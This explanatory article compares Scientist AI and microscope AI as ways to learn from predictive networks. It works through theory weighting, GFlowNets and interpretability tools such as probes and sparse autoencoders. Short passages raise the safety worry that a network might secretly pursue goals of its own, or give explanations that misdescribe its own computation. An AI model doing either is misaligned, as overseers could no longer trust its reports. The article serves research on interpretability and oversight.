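# Scientist AI and microscope AI: stated theories versus knowledge read out of neural networks

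## Two ways to learn from a machine that predicts well

Scientist AI and microscope AI are two proposals for learning about the world from artificial intelligence without building an agent, a system that chooses actions to reach goals. Both start from the observation that a system that predicts something well has usually learned something about it. A Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit LawZero are developing, would write its hypotheses in readable language and attach probabilities to them. In microscope AI, an idea associated with the researcher Chris Olah, people train an ordinary predictive network, then look inside it to find out and write down what it has learned.

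### Prediction without a theory

Suppose an astronomer has long records of the planets' past positions and wants to find the law of gravity. She trains a neural network to predict each planet's next position.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. The recorded positions enter as numbers. The network multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple fixed function and hands the results to a further layer, which repeats the steps with weights of its own. The numbers that appear along the way are the activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay put once training has ended; together they make up the network's internals. The last layer produces the predicted position. At the start the weights are random and the predictions worthless. Training compares each prediction with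 the recorded position, works out for every weight which direction of change would have made the error smaller, and shifts them all a little that way, over and over. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, write the result as a single function, in which the weights fix what f does:

next position = f(current position, previous position, …, first position)

The astronomer now has f, which predicts well but gives her nothing she can read. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of this kind about as large as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The tables that turn horizontal and vertical coordinates into numbers the network can work with hold more than ten million weights alone (7,000 possible values for each coordinate, 768 weights for each value). No weight in the network has a label such as "mass"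 or "distance".

Size is not the only difficulty, because quite different calculations can give the same predictions. For example, Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rule predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but Vafa and colleagues point out that it didn't explain why planets move that way or help with problems other than their paths. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and many other phenomena.

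Take a planet on a circular orbit (a circle is a special ellipse), in units where the orbit's radius and the strength of the sun's pull, GM, both equal 1. The astronomer records its position every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). A program that fits ellipses uses all the earlier positions to find the curve, continues along it and arrives at (0.9801, 0.1987). A program based on Newton's law needs only the last two positions:

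next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (GM / d³) × current × Δt²

Here d is the planet's distance from the sun and Δt is the time between observations. "2 × current − previous" repeats the planet's last step, as if nothing pulled on it, and the remaining term bends the path towards the sun. The answer is (0.9799, 0.1987). Only one of the two programs contains gravity, but their answers differ by about a ten-thousandth of the orbit's radius, and shorter time steps shrink the gap.

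A trained network might be doing either of these things, or neither. Liu and colleagues got both from similar networks by changing how many past positions the network could use. Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted orbits very well, but when they retrained it to output forces, those forces implied a nonsensical law. So an accurate forecast of Mars does not give the astronomer her law, which a person or a machine still has to write down.

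### Olah's proposal

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described the microscope idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a summary of Olah's thinking. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. At the time, Olah led the Clarity team at OpenAI, which worked on interpretability, research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. In a comment on the post, Olah called the summary pretty accurate, credited Nick Cammarata with the term "microscope AI" and said that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea.

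The recipe is to train a network to predict a large body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it learned, and let those insights guide people's actions. A fuller version also applies the tools during training, to check that the network is only modelling its data and is not searching for ways to reach some goal of its own.

The astronomer would set the forecasts aside and search the network for activations that track the planet's distance from the sun. She would then look for a quantity that falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, and check that the predicted position depends on it. If she found all this, she would have the inverse-square law, even though nobody had trained the network to state it.

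Olah likes to explain the difference with Google Translate. In ordinary use, its value lies in the translations it produces. To translate well, the system must contain a good deal of knowledge about how the two languages work, but almost none of it reaches the user. A microscope would be an interface to that knowledge, and a linguist could learn from it without translating anything. The network may be the same in both cases. One commenter under the post noted that it becomes a microscope through how people use it after training. In an earlier essay, Olah compared visualizing a network to looking through a telescope, which teaches the observer something about telescopes and much more about the stars.

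Olah proposed microscope AI for safety reasons. He thought researchers who worried about AI agents had more or less accepted that someone would have to build them, chiefly because agents looked more competitive. No law requires anyone to build agents, but Olah agreed that microscopes would probably lose to them in open competition. Hubinger lists four ways in which Olah expected interpretability to help with safety, in order of importance. Auditing a network for faults before release comes first, and microscopes come last.

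### Bengio's proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the machine write the theories. One part of its Scientist AI generates theories to explain observations, and another part, itself a neural network, answers questions with probabilities. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build it, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system is given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns a probability of 0.05.

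The astronomer would give the system her records and get back theories written as sentences. In one theory, the planets might move on circles whose centers move along other circles. In another, they might follow ellipses, and in a third, the sun might pull on them with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Each theory's probability rises with its fit to the records and falls with its length. Where the theories disagree about the next position, the system averages their predictions, giving more weight to the more probable theories, so sparse records should lead to an uncertain answer.

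Bengio and colleagues use physics to illustrate why the theory should be kept separate from the answers. The equations of physics take very few bits to write down, but computing exactly what they imply for a collection of molecules is infeasible. A short theory should take comparatively few well-chosen experiments to identify. Once the system has one, it can use the theory to generate as much artificial data as the available computing power allows, then train the question-answering network on that data.

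All this is still a design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the question-answering part, but it only lists requirements for preparing that part's training data and gives no algorithm for doing so. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) describes the work as under way, with much left to do.

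### Common ground and the point of difference

Both proposals aim to produce knowledge about the world without building an agent. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. They want a highly intelligent system that has no goals and can only report probabilities. This lack of preference is modeled on the laws of physics. Fornasiere and colleagues observe that gravity pulls an apple to the ground in the same way whatever the moral character of the person asleep under the tree.

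People who use microscope AI do not rely on the network's outputs, so those outputs are less likely to influence anyone. Steven Byrnes, another commenter on Hubinger's post, thought the important safety feature was that the network does not model the consequences of its outputs, though he considered it an open question whether any training procedure can safely produce such a network. People do act on a Scientist AI's answers, and some forecasts can affect what they predict, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio's group therefore has to design the training so that it never rewards an answer for its effects.

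The two approaches differ mainly in who writes the account of what the machine has learned, and when. With a microscope, people write it after training, and the network predicts equally well without it. With a Scientist AI, the system writes it, both when it forms theories and when it answers questions. Under the 2026 design, the network can answer a question directly with a number. Alternatively, the system can first propose relevant statements about things nobody has observed, estimate how likely they are, and base its answer on them. It can then return the number along with those statements, which Bengio and colleagues compare to a proof sketch.

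The two approaches therefore fail in different ways. If the astronomer's tools are too weak, she will most likely get good forecasts but no law, and she will know she has no law. She could also misread what she finds, which is worse. A Scientist AI always gives her a written explanation, so she has to ask whether that explanation had anything to do with the prediction that came with it. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect that the network's intuitive answer to a particular question, often the more precise one, will generally stay uninterpretable. They compare this to a physicist who knows the mechanism behind flowing water but still judges a real stream by fast approximations that she may be unable to put into words. They propose letting users question the system about any part of its justification in as much detail as they like.

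### Faithfulness and legibility

An explanation of a prediction is faithful to the degree that it describes the computation that produced the prediction, and legible to the degree that a competent person can follow and check it in reasonable time. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Olah hoped for both. He imagined a process that turns a network back into computer code, perhaps as much code as the whole Linux kernel. In Hubinger's words, the result would be "faithful to the model and understandable by humans".

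Suppose the astronomer's network fits ellipses, and its forecast comes with a note saying that the sun attracts the planet with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and that this force bends the path to the predicted point. A physics student can follow the note and check it. The note is true of planets but misdescribes how the network made its forecast, because the network computed no force. Now suppose a comet falls in from far away, swings once round the sun and leaves for good. Newton's law covers that path, but a network that can only fit ellipses can't predict it, so a reader who believed the note would expect a good forecast and get a bad one.

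A printout of every weight and every multiplication, used in place of the note, would be completely faithful, but nobody could use it. For a network like the one Vafa and colleagues trained, reading out the coordinate tables alone would take four months of nonstop reading at one number a second.

A single sentence can have both properties, such as "the network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it." The astronomer would still be disappointed, because a faithful report can contain only what the network contains, and this network doesn't represent gravity.

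Gabriel Goh, a member of the Clarity team, commented under Hubinger's post that faithfulness lies on a spectrum. His working test was that an interpretable version should be able to replace the original network with no loss of final accuracy. The team was not interested in looser approximations. This test can miss a difference in how the two versions calculate. In the planets example, replacing the ellipse-fitter with the Newtonian program barely changes accuracy on closed orbits, although the calculation is different. That risk is small for what Goh had in mind, a tidied copy of the network itself with some weights rounded and idle ones removed. It is much larger for an explanation from another source, including one the model writes about itself.

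How much faithfulness matters depends on the astronomer's goal. If she wants to understand gravity, a legible theory is useful even if it doesn't match what the network computed, because she can test it against observations. But to decide whether to rely on the network's forecast for the next comet, she needs an account of what the network does.

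## How a Scientist AI states theories and probabilities

The astronomer's records were measurements, but LawZero wants a Scientist AI to learn from much more, including the text used to train today's leading models. A lot of what people write is mistaken, dishonest or a matter of taste, so the designers have to decide what counts as data before the system can weigh a theory against it.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

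A language model learns to predict what people would write next, errors included. Bengio's group therefore wants to rewrite every source before training, in a form that is certain to be true. Where an author wrote X, the record becomes "this author wrote X", which holds whether or not X does. The group calls this step contextualization. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a conference talk, called it a "truthification pipeline". (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has learned when that differs from what a person would say.)

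In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow only two kinds of record. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, and where and when. Doubtful cases are recorded as communication acts, as are most ordinary ones, from tweets to the claims in scientific papers. For example, the system would learn that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², instead of learning from the bare claim. Text that makes no claim can be recorded the same way, so "Hello!" can become "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'".

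The two forms let a user ask how likely a 14th-century astronomer would be to write that the sun circles the Earth, and separately how likely it is that the sun does so. The astronomer would be very likely to write it, but old books are only evidence about the sun's actual motion, and measurements can outweigh them. The names and dates also help the system learn which sources tend to be right.

Someone must decide which records count as facts, and the line is less sharp than the definition suggests. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although it isn't a single measurement, and they let the pipeline's designers give some scientific statements factual status. If a false statement is recorded as a fact, later evidence can't correct it, because the system treats factual records as certain. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare.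 They recommend checking data quality and, where the stakes are high, having the system express more uncertainty or give no answer.

### Weighing the theories

In this design, a theory is a causal model made up of statements about the world, a list of which ones directly cause which others, and a rule for each link. In the astronomer's case, one statement might give the planet's distance from the sun and another the force on the planet, and the inverse-square law would be the rule linking them.

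The system gives each theory a posterior, the probability it deserves once prior plausibility and data both count. Bengio and colleagues describe the calculation in words in their 2025 paper. In symbols it is:

P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−L) · P(data | theory)

L is the theory's description length, the number of bits needed to write it down in a chosen language. Each extra bit halves the theory's starting weight. The second factor, the likelihood, is the probability the theory assigns to the observed data. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get posteriors that add up to 1, one multiplies the two factors for each theory and divides each product by the sum of all the products.

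Suppose there are only three candidates.

| Theory | Length in bits | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2^(−30) | 2^(−50) | about 2/3 |
| B | 25 | 2^(−26) | 2^(−51) | about 1/3 |
| C | 40 | 2^(−24) | 2^(−64) | about 0.00004 |

C fits the data best, making them 64 times as probable as A does. But C is also 20 bits longer than A, which makes its prior probability about a million times lower, so it ends up about 16,000 times less probable than A. B is five bits longer than A, but its better fit offsets most of that penalty.

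Now the astronomer asks about some future outcome. A gives it a probability of 0.1 and B gives it 0.7. The system averages the two, weighted by their posteriors:

2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.3

C can't change this noticeably, whatever it predicts. If the outcome occurs, B gains weight because B had assigned it a higher probability than A had. The weights shift to about 0.22 for A and 0.78 for B, and the forecast for another trial of the same kind rises to about 0.57.

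If the system had picked only the best theory, it would have answered 0.1. Ordinary training can have a similar effect, because a network that puts all its probability on one good explanation scores as well as one that spreads it over several. Bengio and colleagues worry most about cases where two explanations fit equally well and only one of them implies that an action is harmful. If the system averages over both, the explanation that implies harm keeps half the weight.

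The inputs to this calculation are open to dispute because description length depends on the language the theories are written in, and the 2025 paper leaves the choice of language open. If another notation made B two bits shorter and left A unchanged, the posteriors would swap and the answer would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. A two-bit difference can decide the answer when there is little data, but it hardly matters when there is plenty. The posteriors also add up to 1 even if every candidate is wrong. The 2026 paper therefore requires at least one candidate to be correct, and argues that this is plausible because a theory may be a computer program of any length.

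A theory's stated probability would also partly reflect how usable the theory is on the available computers. To find a theory's likelihood, the system must work out what the theory implies, which is often infeasible for the equations of physics. Bengio and colleagues expect a rough approximation to underestimate how well such a theory fits. Chemistry, which is less general but takes much less computation to apply, would then get more weight for questions about large molecules, as would biology for still larger systems. This is a drawback for someone who wants to know which theory is true, but it is often sensible for forecasting.

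### Sampling theories with GFlowNets

A table can list three theories, but not all possible ones. There are about a trillion different strings of 40 bits, and a serious scientific theory would be much longer. The system can score any one theory by multiplying its prior by its likelihood. To turn that score into a posterior, it would have to divide by the sum of the scores of all possible theories, and there are too many to add up.

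One classical solution, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves from theory to theory and visits the better ones more often. It can be slow and tends to get stuck around one group of good theories when another group lies far away. Bengio's group prefers amortized inference, in which the heavy computation happens once, while a neural network is being trained. The trained network then produces samples or answers quickly. The name, borrowed from accounting, refers to spreading the computation used for training over all the later questions.

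A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is trained to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a given score. Here the objects are theories, and the score is 2^(−L) · P(data | theory). The network writes a theory piece by piece. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces and samples one according to those probabilities. The probability that it writes a particular theory is the product of the probabilities of its choices.

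Suppose A begins with one symbol, while B and C both begin with another. A fully trained network would choose A's symbol two thirds of the time. After the other symbol, it would nearly always continue to B, and to C only about once in 8,000 times. The "flow" in the name refers to probability running through these branching choices like water through pipes. The amount that reaches each theory should match the theory's score.

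Training has to find those probabilities without knowing the total of all scores. One common method treats the total as one more adjustable number, Z, and aims for this equality:

Z × P(network writes the theory) = 2^(−L) × P(data | theory)

This version of the equation holds when each theory can be written in only one order; otherwise it needs another factor. The network writes a theory, the program computes both sides of the equation, and training adjusts the weights and Z to shrink the gap between the logarithms of the two sides. In the example, the correct Z is about 1.5 × 2^(−50). Suppose Z is already right but the network writes A 90% of the time and B 10%. The left side is then 35% too large for A and 70% too small for B, so training makes A rarer and B more common. Once the two sides agree for every theory, the network writes A two thirds of the time and B one third, whereas a network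 trained only to get the highest score would write A every time.

The 2025 design then uses these samples to produce artificial data for the question-answering network. If it simulates 900 worlds, each built from a sampled theory, about 600 follow A, and the outcome occurs in 60 of them. About 300 follow B, and the outcome occurs in 210 of those. The outcome therefore occurs in 270 of the 900 worlds, or 30%. A network that learns to predict the outcome across all these worlds will answer 0.3, which matches the weighted average, without having to list any theories when it is asked a question. More simulated worlds can always improve the network, so how accurately it reproduces the average depends on computing power rather than on the amount of real data collected. The real data still limit how good the theories are.

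The search is the weak point, because a GFlowNet learns about a theory's score only by trying that theory or by generalizing from similar ones. Bengio and colleagues compare the task to finding all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. The network may never find a good theory that is unlike anything it has tried, and nobody could tell from the samples that the theory was missing. The paper suggests giving the system all existing human theories as candidates. This guards against overlooking what scientists already know, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will find anything better.

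### The Explainer and the Predictor

By 2026 the question-answering network, which Bengio and colleagues now call the Predictor, had become the center of the design. It takes a statement y and some context x and estimates the posterior probability that y is true given x. A direct answer takes a single pass through the network. In the slower route, a second trained model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements, which are statements about things nobody has observed.

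Suppose someone asks whether a newly discovered comet will return within 200 years. The Explainer might propose the latent statement "the comet is on a closed orbit". From the observations so far, the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.4. The system then draws a truth value at random, "true" in 40% of draws. If the draw comes up true, the Predictor puts the chance of a return within 200 years at 0.5. If it comes up false, the comet is leaving for good and the chance is 0. The system repeats the draw many times and averages the results, which is called a Monte Carlo average. It will come close to:

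0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2

The average of ten draws is typically off by about 0.08, and the average of a thousand by less than 0.01. Random draws are unnecessary for a single latent statement, since the exact sum is short, but thirty statements have more than a billion combinations of true and false. The Explainer can also suggest how the statements depend on each other. The Predictor then assigns each statement a probability conditional on those before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole chain.

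This multiplication works because the probabilities are assigned to statements about the world. A language model instead assigns probabilities to wordings, so it may give "the comet's orbit is closed" and "the comet travels round the sun on an ellipse" very different probabilities because people use one phrasing more, even though both describe the same situation.

The same Predictor might have answered 0.35 if asked directly. It would then contradict itself, because the law of total probability requires the direct answer to equal the average over the latent statement. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests existing language models for this kind of consistency, points out that a predictor that violates this law gives answers that depend on how someone breaks the question down. Training a Scientist AI would penalize such contradictions, so the direct answer and the average should converge as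 training continues. Until they do, the paper expects the average, which is slower to compute, to be more coherent.

In the 2026 paper, the Explainer is a way to save computation, "not an independent source of truth", and the Predictor evaluates whatever it proposes. Whenever a record reports that somebody claimed x, the Explainer must include x itself among the latent statements. For example, if an observatory announces that the comet's orbit is closed, the candidate explanations for the announcement must include "the comet's orbit is closed". The Explainer may add others, such as "the observatory misread its images".

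This rule gives the Predictor more practice in judging whether something is true. Outside mathematics and the measured parts of science, hardly any training records are factual, but with the rule the Predictor can practice on every reported claim. Bengio and colleagues also expect true statements to do well as explanations. If ten observatories report that a comet has a closed orbit, one fact about the comet accounts for all ten reports, while the alternative needs ten separate mistakes or a common cause for them. The argument is weaker where a common cause is easy to find, as when people repeat a popular error and produce thousands of matching reports. The system would have to learn who copied from whom, and the names and dates in the records should help. The paper assumes that factual explanations will dominate and leaves this for builders to test.

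Before an answer goes out, ordinary program code around the Predictor makes two further checks. The first concerns forecasts that influence what they predict. Suppose publishing a forecast q for a candidate changes her chance of winning to 0.4 + 0.2q. If the program published 0.3, her chance would become 0.46 and the forecast would be wrong. Only 0.5 remains correct after publication, so the program should publish that. Some questions have several such numbers or none, and the program must then choose by explicit rules that people can audit. The second check compares the probability of a specified harm with and without releasing the answer, and the system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise that probability too much.

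### What people can read

| Part | Readable? | What a person would see |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Yes | Sentences marked as facts or as somebody's claims |
| Theories | Yes, in most cases | Causes, effects and the rules that link them |
| Latent statements | Yes | Sentences, sometimes with a diagram of how they depend on each other |
| Probabilities | Yes, as numbers | How likely a statement is |
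| How the Predictor reaches a probability | No | Weights and activations |
| How the Explainer chooses its statements | No | Weights and activations |

The astronomer can follow much of the reasoning behind the comet answer. She sees the latent statement and the probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, and she can check the multiplication. If she thinks 0.4 is too low, she can point to that number, which she couldn't do if she saw only the final answer of 0.2.

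She can't see why the Predictor chose 0.4. If she asks, the Explainer might cite the comet's speed or the quality of the images, each with its own probability. Those probabilities also come straight from the network, so however many questions she asks, the written explanation ends in numbers that have no written explanation. As the 2025 paper acknowledges, being able to question every part of a justification doesn't make the network's intuitive answers interpretable.

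Theories are readable only "in most cases" because the design allows unreadable ones. Bengio and colleagues note that the generator could, as a last resort, propose a theory consisting of the settings of a specialized machine-learning model. The length penalty makes this less likely. For the planet network in the previous section, the coordinate tables alone would take more than 160 million bits at 16 bits per weight. A theory that long can be more probable than a short one only if it fits the data enormously better. That is possible with enough data, particularly where nobody has found a short theory that works.

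Readability also depends on the sentences meaning what they appear to mean. The training data don't directly label latent statements as true or false, so the system could in principle use a statement to mean something other than what its wording suggests. Bengio named this problem when a listener at his talk asked which part of the program might prove hard. He had arguments against such drift but could not completely rule it out, and he proposed tests that compare how the system and a normal language model use a statement.

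The 2026 paper argues that a statement's meaning is less likely to drift when the statement has many ties to the data, as statements about comets do. The same words name both the content of people's claims and the latent fact, so the meaning has to fit the statement's paraphrases and translations, the measurements that bear on it, and the statements that contradict it. A hidden second meaning would fit some of these but not others, and it would take extra bits to describe. The argument is weaker for new scientific concepts that appear in few records, and a Scientist AI is most useful where it proposes such concepts. The paper also acknowledges that the network may hold beliefs it never states. A separate problem is whether the statements it does make describe the computation behind an answer.

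### From the 2025 plan to a working system

The two papers use theories differently. In the 2025 paper, one network writes whole causal theories, and a second learns from worlds simulated with them. The 2026 pipeline has no separate stage for writing out theories. Theories still define the correct answer, because the posterior is a weighted average over causal models, but the Predictor learns to approximate that posterior with the help of the Explainer's latent statements. A user would therefore mostly read fragments of theories, such as the sentence about the comet's orbit. To compare theories A, B and C as wholes, she would have to query the Predictor for the probability of each one, written as a statement.

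The 2026 paper is also less specific about training. The earlier plan relied on GFlowNets and related methods, while the later one requires the measure of error to be zero when the Predictor matches the posterior and positive otherwise. For an early implementation, it cites work by Tristan Deleu and others, who used GFlowNets to sample causal models.

The plans also differ on whether to start from an existing model. In the short-term track of the 2025 paper, researchers would fine-tune a frontier model to check the actions of other AI systems. In the long-term track, they would train a model from scratch. The 2026 Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, because it would then inherit habits learned by imitating people. The authors say that experiments with a converted language model could still provide evidence about the approach.

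Several steps are so far only requirements. Contextualization still lacks an algorithm, and it would have to process something like the whole training data of a modern language model. The authors assume that the Predictor gets close to the posterior on the questions people ask and that it understands what statements mean. They propose testing this understanding with paraphrases and with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they state a fact or report a claim. They also argue that a Scientist AI could match the predictive ability of language models with the same data and computing power, but they call this an engineering requirement and have not tested it. The mathematics shows what would follow if builders met all these conditions.

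Researchers have built some of the components a Scientist AI would need. According to Bengio and colleagues, GFlowNets have generated causal theories and sampled them approximately in proportion to their posterior probabilities. As of 2025, this had worked only in particular domains, for theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to write. A system covering science in general would need to write far longer theories and score them against far more data.

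As of late November 2026, the leading entries on LawZero's research page don't include a trained Scientist AI. They include the design papers and an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Researchers disturbed the models' activations while they processed one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. The experiment doesn't test any part of the Scientist AI pipeline.

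Larger experiments may follow. In July 2026, the nonprofit LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources. LawZero said these would be essential for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. In November, Be Giant's magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as one that researchers were building.

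## How knowledge is read out of a trained network

A working Scientist AI doesn't exist yet, but the tools for microscope AI do, and researchers already use them on language models with billions of weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts microscope AI among the field's goals and divides the inspection of a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Before these steps, the astronomer must choose a network worth inspecting, and afterward she must restate what she found as a claim about planets and test it on fresh data.

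A network is most promising when it predicts better than the best methods people have designed, because it then probably represents something they don't know. The astronomer should compare its predictions with theirs on records she kept out of training. The orbit network that Vafa and colleagues trained showed that a network can predict well without representing the law.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

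She might start with single neurons. A neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations, so she could plot its value against the planet's distance, speed and other properties. Some neurons track one property, but many respond to several unrelated ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars.

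The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions (one dimension per neuron). Each feature is then a direction, a fixed combination of values across the neurons, and the directions have to overlap. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy network that demonstrates this. It compresses a list of feature strengths, x, into a shorter list of activations, h, and then tries to recover the original:

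h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. The second line measures how far h points along each direction, adds a constant b and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x, especially for the more important features.

Suppose five features share two neurons, with their directions evenly spaced round a circle and b = −0.31 for each feature.

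| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0.31, 0.95) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| Recovered when only 1 is on | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovered when 1 and 3 are on | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is on alone, the network recovers it at reduced strength, and ReLU removes its interference with neighbouring features. When features 1 and 3 are on together, the network recovers neither and instead outputs feature 2, which is off. The scheme therefore works well only if features are rarely on at the same time. A single neuron's value is also ambiguous. A value of 0.31 in the first neuron could mean that feature 2 is on, or feature 5, or feature 1 at about a third of its strength. Larger layers have room for many more features, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially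 with the number of neurons.

For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that neurons can respond to several things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They also cite evidence that networks represent some properties in more complicated ways than as single directions. Most of the tools below look for directions, so they can miss such properties.

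### Looking for a known concept with a probe

If the astronomer suspects that the network represents distance from the sun, she can train a linear probe, which estimates distance as a weighted sum of activations. With three neurons, the formula is:

estimated distance = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + b

She fits the weights w and the constant b on positions whose distances she knows. Suppose she gets w = (0.4, 0.3, −0.1) and b = 0.1. For activations of (0.5, 2, −1), the estimate is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0. If such estimates are accurate for positions she didn't use in fitting, the activations contain information about distance.

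The probe may be reading the planet's speed instead of its distance, because on any one orbit a planet moves faster the closer it is to the sun. The orbit network also receives the planet's coordinates, so a more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could compute distance from traces of them even if the orbit network never does.

Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control task, in which each kind of input gets an arbitrary label. Suppose a probe sorts positions into near and far with 92% accuracy. If it also learns the arbitrary labels with 90% accuracy, its success may only reflect its flexibility. An accuracy of 55% on the arbitrary labels would make a much stronger case that the activations encode distance. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, it may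 be present in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

### Finding unknown concepts with a sparse autoencoder

A probe can find only what the astronomer thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. To find concepts she hasn't thought of, the astronomer needs a tool that generates candidates without her specifying them first.

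A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder E turns the activations h into feature strengths z, and a decoder D adds up the features' directions in those strengths to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Leaving out a constant in the decoder, this gives:

z = ReLU(E·h + c)

ĥ = D·z

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

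The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which discourages the use of many features.

If the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, the autoencoder could use the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or the third alone at strength 5. Both reconstruct (3, 4) exactly, but with λ = 0.1 the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. Training also sets its strength slightly too low, at 4.95, because the reduction in penalty outweighs the small error. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. For example, a TopK autoencoder keeps the k strongest features and sets the others to zero.

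The method relies on the network's own features also being the ones that give the sparsest description of its activations. This can fail when one concept implies another. Suppose one direction stands for "starts with S" and a perpendicular one for the word "short", and both are present at strength 1 whenever "short" appears. Using both features incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ, while a merged feature pointing halfway between them incurs about 1.41λ. The autoencoder then tends to learn the merged feature, and the "starts with S" feature stays off for "short", which researchers call absorption. In the orbit network, a feature for the sun's pull might stay off for Mercury because a Mercury feature had absorbed it.

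Larger dictionaries also split one feature into several. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) discusses a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that became three features in a larger dictionary, one of them for digits. Further autoencoders, trained on the dictionaries themselves, showed that many features from large dictionaries were combinations of simpler features similar to those in smaller dictionaries. No dictionary size therefore gives the one correct list of features.

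Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, had the same problem with a related tool at the AI company Anthropic. They wrote twelve prompts that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They also found that features became less general as the dictionary grew.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recurred across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and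 prediction. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in text, although together they covered similar regions of activation space from run to run. The astronomer should therefore train several autoencoders and be wary of any feature that appears in only one.

Even a feature that recurs may not be one the network uses, and nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real networks. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features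 were among the most common, which is a serious drawback for discovering anything new. TopK recovered 99.9% when every feature was equally common, so the method can work under favourable conditions.

Other tests on artificial data also show that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the right features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, got nearly perfect reconstructions in 200 fits but never recovered the full set of true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found that a more flexible type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting the interference between overlapping features. They argue that a design that fails on artificial data, where every feature is a direction by construction, is unlikely to work on real language models.

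Korznikov and colleagues also tested real models. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they fixed part of the network at random values or kept it close to those values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
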